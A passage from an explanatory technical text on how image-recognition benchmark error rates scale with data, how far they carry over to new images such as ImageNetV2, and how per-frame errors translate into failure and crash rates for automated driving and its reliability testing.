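The exponent α determines how fast the error falls, and ε∞ is the floor it approaches. If the floor is zero, halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as many images. With an illustrative exponent of 0.3, that is 2^3.33, or about 10 times as many. A network with an 8% error rate after a million images would then need 10 million to reach 4%, 100 million to reach 2% and a billion to reach 1%.

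The same arithmetic can keep error rates higher for small groups. If a network learned about each group only from that group's images, a group with a hundredth as many images as another would have about four times the error rate (100^0.3 ≈ 4). Collecting more images in the same proportions would lower both rates but leave their ratio unchanged. In practice, groups share many features, so the gap may be smaller.

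*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, from 2021, proposes a reason for the slow decline. It treats images as points on a smooth surface with many dimensions, one for each way they can vary. The more dimensions the surface has, the more examples it takes to bring a new image noticeably closer to one the network has already seen. In the paper's experiments, the exponent depended strongly on the kind of images but didn't change when classes were merged into broader ones.

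Published scaling exponents for image models vary widely. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) measured them for networks trained on ImageNet, and *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) measured them for networks trained on images of plants against plain backgrounds. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, measured them for networks pretrained on a private Google collection and then given ten labelled images per ImageNet class.

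Two newer studies tested networks "zero-shot", meaning they matched images to class names without training on ImageNet's labels. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) used up to 100 billion image-text pairs from the web. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) compared two designs, CLIP and MaMMUT. Their exponents are for total computation, which grows with the size of both the network and the dataset, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

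| Study | What increases | Exponent | Increase that halves the error above the floor | Fitted floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, top-1 error | training images | 0.309 | 9.4 times | – |
| The same, with five guesses per image | training images | 0.488 | 4.1 times | – |
| Plant images | training images | 0.62 | 3.1 times | none reached |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | images seen in pretraining | 0.24 to 0.40 | 18 to 5.7 times | depends on the exponent |
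| Wang and colleagues, largest dataset | image-text pairs seen | 0.52 | 3.8 times | 23.3% |
| Nezhurina and colleagues, CLIP | computation | 0.227 | 21 times | 11.1% |
| Nezhurina and colleagues, MaMMUT | computation | 0.233 | 20 times | 7.6% |

When the error is already near its floor, more training lowers it only slightly, even if the exponent is high. Wang and colleagues' network has an error rate of 24.9%, only 1.6 points above its fitted floor. Training on 3.8 times as many pairs would lower the error by just 0.8 points.

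The fits are also unreliable for predicting results with much more training data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted the same results almost equally well up to 500 million images. The best fit was 0.24, but 0.40 gave the best predictions beyond a billion images.

The floors do not measure the Bayes error either. When Nezhurina and colleagues changed how the learning rate varied during training, MaMMUT's floor moved from 7.6% to 19.8%, and a MaMMUT network they trained on more data already has an error rate of 19.7%, just below that floor. Wang and colleagues' floor of 23.3% is far above the error rate of about 9% that networks tuned to ImageNet reach on the same pictures. A curve may flatten only because one way of training is near the lowest error rate it can reach.

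The size of the network also limits how much extra data can reduce error. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) found that with a fixed network, error falls as a power of the dataset size and then flattens out at a level that depends on the network. In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues compared networks given ten labelled images per ImageNet class. When they increased the pretraining data from 300 million to 3 billion images, the best accuracy of ViT-L/16, a large network, rose from 79.5% to 81.5%, while that of the much smaller ViT-S/16 rose only from 67.5% to 67.6%. A car's network may therefore gain little from extra data unless it is also made larger.

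### Which causes more data reduces

The experiment by Wang and colleagues is a good test of whether more varied data helps with rare subtypes. They drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from their 100 billion, then trained networks on each subset and on the full set. Every network processed 100 billion examples in total, with repeats for the smaller sets, so the main difference was the variety of the data. The table shows error rates for their largest network.

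| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object, ImageNet | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Naming household items from around the world, Dollar Street | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Working out where a photo was taken, Dollar Street | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion image-text pairs hardly helped on ImageNet but cut the error in identifying where photographs were taken by 5.4 points. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains partly to rare concepts that only the largest dataset covers well. This supports the theory about subtypes, but naming household items, which is closer to what a car's network does, improved by only 1.2 points.

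More data also narrowed the differences in error rate between income groups and regions, but it didn't weaken the networks' associations between gender and occupation. One would expect the same of other misleading cues, because a network trained on a larger sample with the same correlation only learns that correlation more precisely. To weaken it, developers need to add pictures that break the pattern, such as dirty dishes with a different label or pedestrians on motorways.

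### Whether much real error is left

Some researchers think that ImageNet networks are close to the best possible score. Zhai and colleagues' largest network scored 1.9 points higher than an earlier one on the original labels (90.45% against 88.55%), but only 0.1 points higher on the corrected ReaL labels. They conclude that ImageNet is probably near saturation. Siméoni and colleagues also describe a plateau, and Guo found that most images that every network misclassifies are mislabeled.

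This view is largely right about top-1 accuracy, but a better network can still fix many real errors. Vasudevan and colleagues found that Greedy Soups corrected 209 of ViT-3B's 378 confirmed errors, or 55%. It also made 170 apparent mistakes on images that ViT-3B had got right, though the panel accepted nearly half of its new answers.

The flat scores on ReaL are consistent with this. A score of 90.8% implies an error rate of about 9%, but the expert panel confirmed errors on only about 2% of images for a network of similar accuracy. Much of the 9% is probably disagreement about labels, so scores on ReaL may also be limited to less than 100%. The panel's 2% may be too low, because it excludes cases where a network has learned to repeat a wrong label.

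The case for a ceiling is weaker still for detection, since doubtful labels explain few of the objects that detectors miss on COCO.

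## How far a test-set error rate holds for new images

A benchmark error rate applies to future images only if they come from the same distribution as the test images. ImageNet error rates may not hold even for new photographs of the same kind. Researchers have reused the validation images for more than a decade, so networks may fit them unusually well. New photographs may also differ from the old ones in unintended ways. Researchers can check whether the error rate holds by collecting new images with the original procedure and testing existing networks on them.

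### Repeating ImageNet's recipe

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set called ImageNetV2 in four steps:

1. They searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site behind the original images, and kept photographs uploaded at around the same time as those in ImageNet.
2. Crowd workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected every picture that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency.
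3. The grids also included original validation images, so the team could estimate selection frequencies for the old set.
4. For each class, the team drew ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that range. The team then removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand.

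On the resulting 10,000 images, networks scored 11 to 14 points lower than on the validation set. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance could explain a difference of only about one point. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each point of accuracy gained on the old validation images went with a gain of 1.11 points on the new ones. This slope is evidence against overfitting to the old images. Newer networks have been through more rounds of tuning, so if that tuning had merely fitted them to the old images, they would have improved less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They also drew two more test sets from the same pool, which showed how much the choice of images matters.

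| Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old images' frequencies (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain photographs from the same website that passed the same manual check, yet average accuracy differs by up to 14 points between them. The weakest and strongest post-AlexNet networks in the study differ by about as much.

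ImageNetV2 had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the original validation set (0.73 against 0.71), so by that measure it should have been no harder.

### A bias in the matching step

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to the rough estimates that ten workers give of a picture's true selection frequency.

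A simplified example shows how this causes a bias. Suppose there are only two kinds of picture: clear ones, which 90% of all workers would select, and doubtful ones, which 50% would select. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their pictures, so say that 80% of them are clear, compared with 30% of the unfiltered new candidates. Now take an old picture and a new one that eight of ten workers selected. The probability of that result is 19.4% for a clear picture and 4.4% for a doubtful one, so by Bayes' theorem

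P(clear | old picture, 8 of 10) = 0.8 × 0.194 / (0.8 × 0.194 + 0.2 × 0.044) ≈ 95%

P(clear | new picture, 8 of 10) = 0.3 × 0.194 / (0.3 × 0.194 + 0.7 × 0.044) ≈ 65%

The two pictures have the same measured frequency, but the new one is much more likely to be a doubtful picture whose measurement came out too high by chance. In a test set made of thousands of such matches, the pictures are less clear on average than in the original set, even though each measurement is right on average. The original measurements can't reveal this because they contain the same chance errors.

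Engstrom and colleagues also give a more general model, in which a share c / (n + c) of the matched set's pictures is distributed like the unfiltered pool and the rest like ImageNet. Here n is the number of workers per picture, and c depends on the two populations. With their illustrative value of c = 4, the unfiltered-pool share is 29% for ten workers and 9% for forty.

To test the explanation, they had 40 new workers judge each picture in ImageNetV2 and in a sample of the old set. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the new set had previously scored slightly higher. They also repeated the matching on the original team's data with five workers per picture instead of ten. This made the measurements noisier, and the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

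They then reweighted the ImageNetV2 pictures to match the old set's selection frequencies. Reweighting with the frequencies measured by 40 workers shrank the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Two statistical corrections for the noise that remains with 40 workers lowered it further, to 4.6 and 3.6 points. Their main estimate is 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5, so the bias accounts for roughly 8 of the 11.7 points.

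Several things could explain the remaining 3.6 points, including overfitting and a change in workers' standards over the years. Both the original and the later workers approved the old images, but only the later workers approved the new ones. After the correction, the slope of the line is 1.01 (±0.09). This weakens the original argument against overfitting, though newer networks still show no sign of gaining less on new images.

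The correction explains why the networks made more errors on ImageNetV2, but most of those errors are real mistakes. Networks do worse on pictures that people find less clear, and a car's camera feed isn't filtered to remove them.

### The gap for current networks

Siméoni and colleagues report ImageNetV2 results for DINOv3, its predecessor DINOv2, and competitors such as PEcore, SigLIP 2 and Web-DINO, which are also from 2025.

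| Network | Validation | ImageNetV2 | Drop | Validation images with ReaL labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 7.0 | 90.4 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 81.6 | 7.7 | 90.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 7.5 | 90.5 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 77.1 | 8.8 | 88.6 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 7.8 | 89.9 |

The drop in accuracy from the ImageNet validation set to ImageNetV2 is smaller than in 2019 but still large relative to the error rate. DINOv3 gets 11.6% of the validation images wrong and 18.6% of the ImageNetV2 images, an error rate 1.6 times as high. Extending the straight line that related the two accuracies in 2019 gives an expected error rate of 22.1% on ImageNetV2, 3.5 points above the actual rate. But that line was fitted to networks with at most 83% validation accuracy, and it may not hold at DINOv3's 88.4%.

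The ReaL scores can't settle whether accuracy carries over to new photographs, because ReaL is a relabelling of the old ones.

ImageNetV2 has faulty labels too. Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which two very different networks, GPT-5.4 and a large version of SigLIP 2, gave the same answer. This shared answer contradicted the corrected labels for 4.7% of such images in the original set and the ImageNetV2 labels for 11.2% of such images in the new one. They attribute the difference to bad labels, which gives at least 436 mislabelled images out of 10,000. This assumes that the networks are equally reliable on both sets, which is doubtful if the new pictures are less clear. ImageNetV2 also has only one label per image, so a second valid answer counts as a contradiction. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) describes this mismatch as one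 of the least measured causes of the accuracy drop.

As on the validation set, most of the ImageNetV2 images that all of Guo's 66 classifiers get wrong are mislabelled (67%).

DINOv3's 18.6% error rate on the new images overstates its real errors, as does its 11.6% on the old ones. The seven-point gap between them doesn't show that DINOv3 has overfitted to the validation set. If the matching bias explained the same share of the gap as it did in 2020, about two points would remain. A similar correction for today's networks is hard to find, as are replications of COCO and Cityscapes.

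### Repeated use of one test set

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping a test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. An extreme case shows why. Suppose a test has 10,000 images in two equally common classes. Someone submits 400 lists of random guesses, reverses every list that scores below 50%, and combines all 400 by majority vote. With k lists and n images, the vote's expected accuracy on the test is about

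Φ(0.8 × √(k / n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here that is 56%, although the vote would still get only half of any new images right. The scores showed which lists to reverse, and in this way leaked information about the test labels.

Real developers don't submit random guesses, so measuring the effect in practice takes experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) analysed 120 Kaggle contests. Kaggle splits each contest's test data into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public score after every submission, but the private score, which decides the winner, stays hidden until the end. The split is normally random, so both parts come from the same distribution and a lower private score can't be explained by harder examples.

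In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within two points and was negative about as often as positive. Five contests had larger gaps, but their test sets were very small or their splits weren't random. Signs of overfitting were more common among the top submissions, but the effect there was typically below one point, even in contests with up to 35,000 submissions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples, a fifth as many as in ImageNet's validation set.

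Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much choosing a network's settings on the test set raises its reported accuracy. They trained each network with 30 random combinations of settings, then picked the best using either separate validation data or the test data. Picking on the test data raised reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on three language tasks with much less data.

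The rankings barely changed when every network had this advantage, but when only one network had it, 18 of the 40 networks tested overtook a competitor. Random search is a mild form of tuning because it doesn't use earlier results to choose the next settings, so a search that does could inflate scores further. However, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no such harm in about 60% of the searches it examined.

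The effect may be so small partly because networks resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows that ImageNet networks agree in their predictions far more than their accuracy alone would imply, and proves that this similarity limits overfitting to the test set. Testing a thousand similar networks gives developers far fewer chances to find one that scores well by luck than testing a thousand unrelated ones.

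Reusing the test set has therefore probably added less than a percentage point to ImageNet scores. That is too little to explain the ImageNetV2 gap, but it could matter when comparing the leading networks, which are often only a few tenths of a point apart. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the ImageNetV2 results can't rule out an inflation that raises every network's score by the same amount.

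### What the collections leave out

Even without overfitting, benchmark images differ from what a camera records in ordinary use. ImageNet's makers kept only photographs in which a convincing majority of workers saw the object. Few people upload a picture of a pedestrian half hidden behind a van at dusk, and the workers might well have rejected one. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* notes that ImageNet over-represents iconic views of a single object. COCO's scenes are more crowded, but they also come from photographs that people chose to take and upload to Flickr.

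The class frequencies are artificial too. ImageNet has 50 validation images for each class, however rare the object is in daily life. Suppose a network gets 2% of one class wrong and 20% of another. Its error rate is 11% if the classes are equally common, but 2.9% if the easier class makes up 95% of the images. The error rate on a balanced test set can therefore be much higher or lower than the error rate in use.

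Cityscapes images come from a camera in a moving car, so no photographer chose the subjects. But Cordts and colleagues recorded them in daylight, in spring, summer and autumn, and avoided heavy rain and snow. Most of the cities are German. All the images from a given city are in the same split, so the test measures performance in cities that are new to the network, though with the same camera and similar streets and weather.

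The Cityscapes team also picked the frames for fine labelling by hand, to include many different objects and street layouts. Ordinary driving includes long stretches of nearly empty road, which are presumably easier, and night, snow and low sun, which are harder. The error rate in ordinary use could therefore be lower or higher than on the benchmark.

### Where "same distribution" ends

Researchers disagree about whether ImageNetV2 has the same distribution as ImageNet's original validation set. It was meant to reproduce that distribution, but *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) counts only the original set as in-distribution and treats ImageNetV2 as a natural shift. The second view fits the evidence better, because a slightly different selection of images changed the error rate considerably, even though the classes, the website and the instructions to workers were the same.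 A distribution therefore depends on the rule for choosing images as well as on their source.

Training and test images are sure to share a distribution only if both are drawn at random from the same pool, as in most Kaggle contests. A car's developer can approximate this by recording everything the cameras capture and drawing test frames at random from trips not used in training. The number of test frames needed depends on how rare the failures are. The resulting error rate applies to those cameras, places and seasons. If the fleet expands to another country or the manufacturer fits a new lens, the developer needs new test images.

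The conditions in which a system is meant to be used can differ from those in its test set. Manufacturers define an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather in which a system is supposed to work. They can include rain in that domain even if the test set has no images of rain. A car driving in rain would then be operating as intended, but its measured error rate would no longer apply.

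ObjectNet, a set of photographs that people took at home of household objects in unusual positions and from odd angles, gives an idea of how much accuracy can fall under new conditions. Siméoni and colleagues report that DINOv3 scores 79.0% on it, 9.4 points below its validation accuracy, while DINOv2 falls by 20.9 points to 66.4%. ObjectNet covers only some of ImageNet's classes, so the new conditions don't explain these drops entirely. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two networks, which are 1.1 points apart on the validation set, 1.9 on ImageNetV2 and 12.6 on ObjectNet.

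## From errors per image to failures per hour of use

Safety targets for vehicles limit failures per hour or per mile, but benchmarks count errors per image. Multiplying a benchmark's error rate by the number of images a camera records per hour doesn't give a reliable failure rate, because a test set of limited size can only establish that the error rate is below a certain level, and most errors on single frames don't affect how a car drives.

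### The rule of three

Suppose a network makes no errors at all on n independent test images. Its true error rate p could still be above zero, since the probability of a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean test would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The factor of 3 grows with the confidence required, and Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculate that it becomes 9.2 at a confidence of 99.99%.

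For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the bound is 3 / 50,000, or 6 errors in 100,000 images. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 108,000 frames an hour, so even a perfect score would leave room for

108,000 × 0.00006 ≈ 6.5 errors an hour

The Cityscapes test split has only 1,525 images. An error here has to be something that either happens in an image or doesn't, such as missing a whole pedestrian. If a network made no such error on any test image, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 0.2% of images, or 212 errors an hour (one every 17 seconds).

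At the major-error rate that the expert panel found for ViT-3B on ImageNet, a network classifying a camera's output would get roughly 900 frames an hour obviously wrong.

These hourly figures rest on five assumptions:

1. The test images are independent random draws from the images that the car will record, with the same camera, roads, weather and mix of objects.
2. The labels are right, so a clean test has no hidden errors.
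3. Nobody used the test images to train or choose the network.
4. The network and the driving conditions stay the same after the test.
5. Every wrong frame counts as a failure, and nothing else in the car corrects it.

The hourly average holds even if the car's frames aren't independent. If errors come in bursts, the car has fewer incidents, but each lasts longer.

Even a perfect score could not prove an error rate below 6.5 an hour. That figure doesn't predict any car's error rate, because ImageNet's photographs don't come from a car's camera and all three benchmarks contain label errors. It also counts every wrong frame as a failure, which is much too pessimistic.

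### Which errors can cause a crash

Whether a missed object matters depends on its distance and the car's speed. A car that travels at speed v, reacts after a time t and then brakes with a deceleration b stops within

d = v × t + v² / (2b)

With a reaction time of half a second and hard braking at 8 m/s², the stopping distance is 19 metres at 50 km/h and 100 metres at 130 km/h. At 50 km/h, a car that fails to detect a pedestrian 40 metres away can travel another 21 metres before it must start to react, which gives the detector 1.5 seconds, or 45 frames, to find the pedestrian. At 130 km/h, the car is already too close to stop in time.

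Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, use this kind of reasoning to turn a detector's misses into collisions per hour. The researchers, from Intel and Mobileye, call a perception error safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision, for example by preventing an emergency stop. For a vehicle ahead, this happens when

real distance < required safe distance < perceived distance

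For an undetected vehicle, the perceived distance is infinite. A safety-relevant error is severe if it could cause a collision with serious or fatal injuries. Even then, a collision happens only in a dangerous situation, such as when the vehicle ahead is braking. The model therefore multiplies two quantities:

collisions per hour = severe misses per hour × probability of a dangerous situation

Oboril and colleagues estimated severe misses by running PointPillars, a detector for lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses), on 1.4 hours of driving data from Lyft. They assumed the worst case, in which the car drives at the speed limit and the undetected vehicle is standing still. The detector finds only about 90% of objects, but in 25,200 frames it had three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. Severe misses therefore occurred in less than 0.1% of frames, or 12.1 frames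 an hour.

The probability of a dangerous situation came from 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. At 80 to 100 km/h, cars were in such a situation 30.8% of the time, mostly because they were closing in on a slower vehicle. Above 130 km/h, the share was 11.5%. The average over all speeds is 19.9%, so

12.1 × 0.199 ≈ 2.4 collisions an hour

That is one severe collision every 25 minutes. Human drivers on German motorways have about one per 130,000 hours. Under the model, a detector could have only one frame with a severe miss per 20,000 hours to keep severe collisions to one per 100,000 hours. PointPillars had about 240,000 times as many such frames.

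The estimate is very rough. Oboril and colleagues used a single academic detector to illustrate the method, and a real car, which would combine several sensors, would do much better. They also treat each frame as a new chance of a collision. Counting the three misses as three events instead gives one collision every 2.3 hours. With only three events, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number is wide, from 0.6 to 8.8.

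The model may also be too optimistic because it treats misses and dangerous situations as independent. In dense traffic, vehicles are more likely to hide one another and drivers are more likely to brake suddenly. If misses were twice as common in dangerous situations as on average, the collision rate would double.

Other metrics compare what the car would do with and without the perception errors. A planner-centred score runs the same planning software twice, once on the detector's output and once on the reference labels, and measures how far the two planned paths differ. A missed car in a distant parking space does not affect the score if the planned path stays the same. However, the score depends on the planner, so the developer has to repeat the evaluation after changing it. A cautious planner may slow down anyway, and the score can then miss an error that would cause a crash with a less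 cautious planner.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, show why safety arguments need to connect a component's errors to the vehicle's crash rate. They cite an earlier template that gives "at most 89 crashes per million miles" as an example of a requirement for the whole vehicle. Its example of evidence about one component is a detector that correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The template doesn't explain how the 87% affects the crash rate. To connect the two, Salay and colleagues list the situations in which a misperception could cause a crash, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic, and work out which sequences of errors would cause a crash in each. A developer can then estimate how often the situation arises and how often the detector produces such a sequence.

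### Misses that last for many frames

A car also has a tracker, software that links detections from frame to frame and keeps an object in memory when the detector briefly misses it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash, so the crash requires 14 misses in a row.

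If the detector misses the vehicle in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of missing it in 14 particular frames is 0.1¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion. But misses in successive frames usually come together. Suppose a miss follows a miss with probability q. The probability of 14 misses in a row is then

0.1 × q¹³

The detector in each row of this table misses the vehicle in 10% of frames overall:

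| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Average length of a miss | Probability of missing 14 particular frames in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent misses) | 1.1 frames | 1 in 100 trillion |
| 50% | 2 frames | 1 in 82,000 |
| 90% | 10 frames | 1 in 39 |

All three detectors have the same miss rate per image, so a benchmark of separate photographs can't distinguish them. The developer needs labelled video to measure q. Using a single value of q is still a simplification, because some objects are much harder to detect than others.

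Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, found evidence of such hard objects. They counted how many frames a detector needed to find each new object in a set of video clips. Most delays were roughly what they would be if misses were independent from frame to frame, but there were many more very long delays than that would predict.

Such delays barely change standard scores. When Mao and colleagues deleted the first five detections of every object, mAP fell from 0.64 to 0.63, but the average delay rose from 9.0 frames to 13.8. At 30 frames a second, the extra delay is 0.16 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.2 metres in that time. A faster method that fully processes only every tenth frame had an mAP of 0.613, compared with 0.567 for a half-trained detector that processed every frame, but it took slightly longer to find new objects.

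Trackers themselves often assume that misses are independent, which can make them give up too early. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a distant car that a detector loses for three frames, probably because its black paint absorbs the laser light. Suppose the tracker was 99.9% sure that the car existed, and the detector normally misses 5% of the time. If the tracker treats the three misses as independent, its estimate that the car is still there falls to

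0.05³ × 0.999 / (0.05³ × 0.999 + 0.001) ≈ 11%

If the tracker allows for persistent misses, the estimate is 87.5%, so the tracker keeps the car in memory. Such a tracker can keep track of an object through a gap in detection, but it can't track an object the detector has never found.

Even a short gap in detection can be dangerous. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that in motorway driving, losing detection of the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds (12 frames at 30 frames a second) led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, and braking started 0.6 seconds late on average. In stop-and-go traffic there were fewer collisions, but the car came within a metre of the vehicle ahead in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% under normal perception.

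Several sensors can also cover for one another. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000 times. If their errors have a correlation ρ, the probability that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If the sensors' errors have a correlation of 0.6, about what Gottschalk and colleagues found between separately trained networks on small test pictures, both sensors miss the same 0.6% of pedestrians. The second sensor then prevents only 40% of the misses, rather than 99%. Different kinds of sensor should have less correlated errors than two networks given the same picture. In experiments with up to five simulated sensors, Gottschalk and colleagues found lower correlations, but the combined system still performed much worse than it would have with independent errors.

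### How much testing would be enough

A developer can avoid modelling all these effects by testing the whole car and counting its failures. The rule of three then applies to hours instead of images. To support a claim of at most 10⁻⁸ failures an hour with 95% confidence, the car needs

3 / 10⁻⁸ = 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours

That is about 34,000 years for one car, or 3.4 years for 10,000 cars driving day and night. Such a strict target makes more sense for a large fleet. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), an industry paper, points out that if a million cars were in use at once and each had an accident every million hours, the fleet would have one accident an hour. At 10⁻⁸ failures an hour per car, the same fleet would have one about every four days.

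Engineers knew about this problem long before self-driving cars. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, studied flight-control programs and similar software. If a program fails on each input with probability p and receives K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

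If each frame is an independent chance to fail, p must be below 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one dangerous error in 11 trillion frames, for a camera that records 108,000 frames an hour to meet a target of 10⁻⁸ failures an hour. Demonstrating this rate directly would take about 32 trillion independent test images without a dangerous error, roughly 650 million times the size of ImageNet's validation set.

Fixing errors as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure trend of a program whose developers were removing its bugs to a target of 10⁻⁹ failures in a ten-hour flight. To reach it, the developers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would have taken an expected 340,000 years.

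Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which test results update an earlier belief. If someone knows nothing about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours is

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 0.1% chance of running another million. People could trust it for a million hours after such a short test only if they had believed in its reliability almost as strongly before the test.

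For cars, the best-known figures come from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of nonstop driving at 25 miles an hour. If the fleet's death rate were the same as for human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Testing for injuries is much more feasible because they are about 70 times as common. By the rule of three, about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

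Gottschalk and colleagues calculate how many labelled frames a similar test of perception alone would need. They start from a rate of at most one road death per 250 million kilometres in Germany and assume that frames recorded one to ten metres apart provide separate evidence. They require automated cars to be 10 to 100 times safer than people and allow perception to cause only part of the remaining deaths. They arrive at between 1.5 trillion and 23,000 trillion frames. Labelling even the lower number would cost over a trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

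Most of those frames would show nothing dangerous, but Gottschalk and colleagues reject leaving them out of a direct proof because some fatal accidents with driver-assistance systems began in situations that people would have considered harmless. A developer who wanted to leave out such frames would first have to show that the selection is reliable.

Independent subsystems would greatly reduce the testing needed. Gottschalk and colleagues derive a formula by which two such subsystems could cut the total test distance from 15 billion kilometres to about 520,000. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* uses the same principle to estimate that 100 vehicles could prove a failure rate of one per million hours in a few months.

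However, Butler and Finelli show that testing can't establish that subsystems fail independently. Suppose two subsystems each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably still show no joint failure. The developer might then conclude that the failures are independent and overestimate the system's reliability a thousandfold.

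### Adding earlier evidence and simulation

A developer usually knows something about a car before its road tests, for example from checking a simple backup system that can stop the car. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work out how much such knowledge can shorten the tests. The developer states a confidence θ that the car already meets a strict goal ε, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution of belief that fits this statement. For 95% confidence that the death rate is below a looser limit p, their result comes to approximately

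n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε) miles without a death

If p is the human death rate, a developer with 90% prior confidence needs 69 million miles instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, the distance rises to 476 million miles, because the method makes cautious assumptions about everything the developer doesn't know.

The saving comes almost entirely from the prior confidence. At θ = 95% the formula gives zero miles, because the developer is already 95% sure of something stronger than the claim. At 90%, the 69 million miles only raise confidence by five percentage points, to 95%. A regulator would therefore need to examine the evidence for the 90% at least as carefully as the driving record, and that evidence is hard to get for a neural network. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come mainly from simpler safety systems that don't use machine learning.

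Miles driven with an old network aren't direct evidence about the safety of an updated one. In one of their examples, a car has completed the 69 million miles and then receives a software update. If the developer is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death to support the same claim. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, more than the original version needed.

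These calculations still treat each mile as independent, although cars often meet the same conditions many times in a row. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) extends the method to correlated test results, so it suits cars better.

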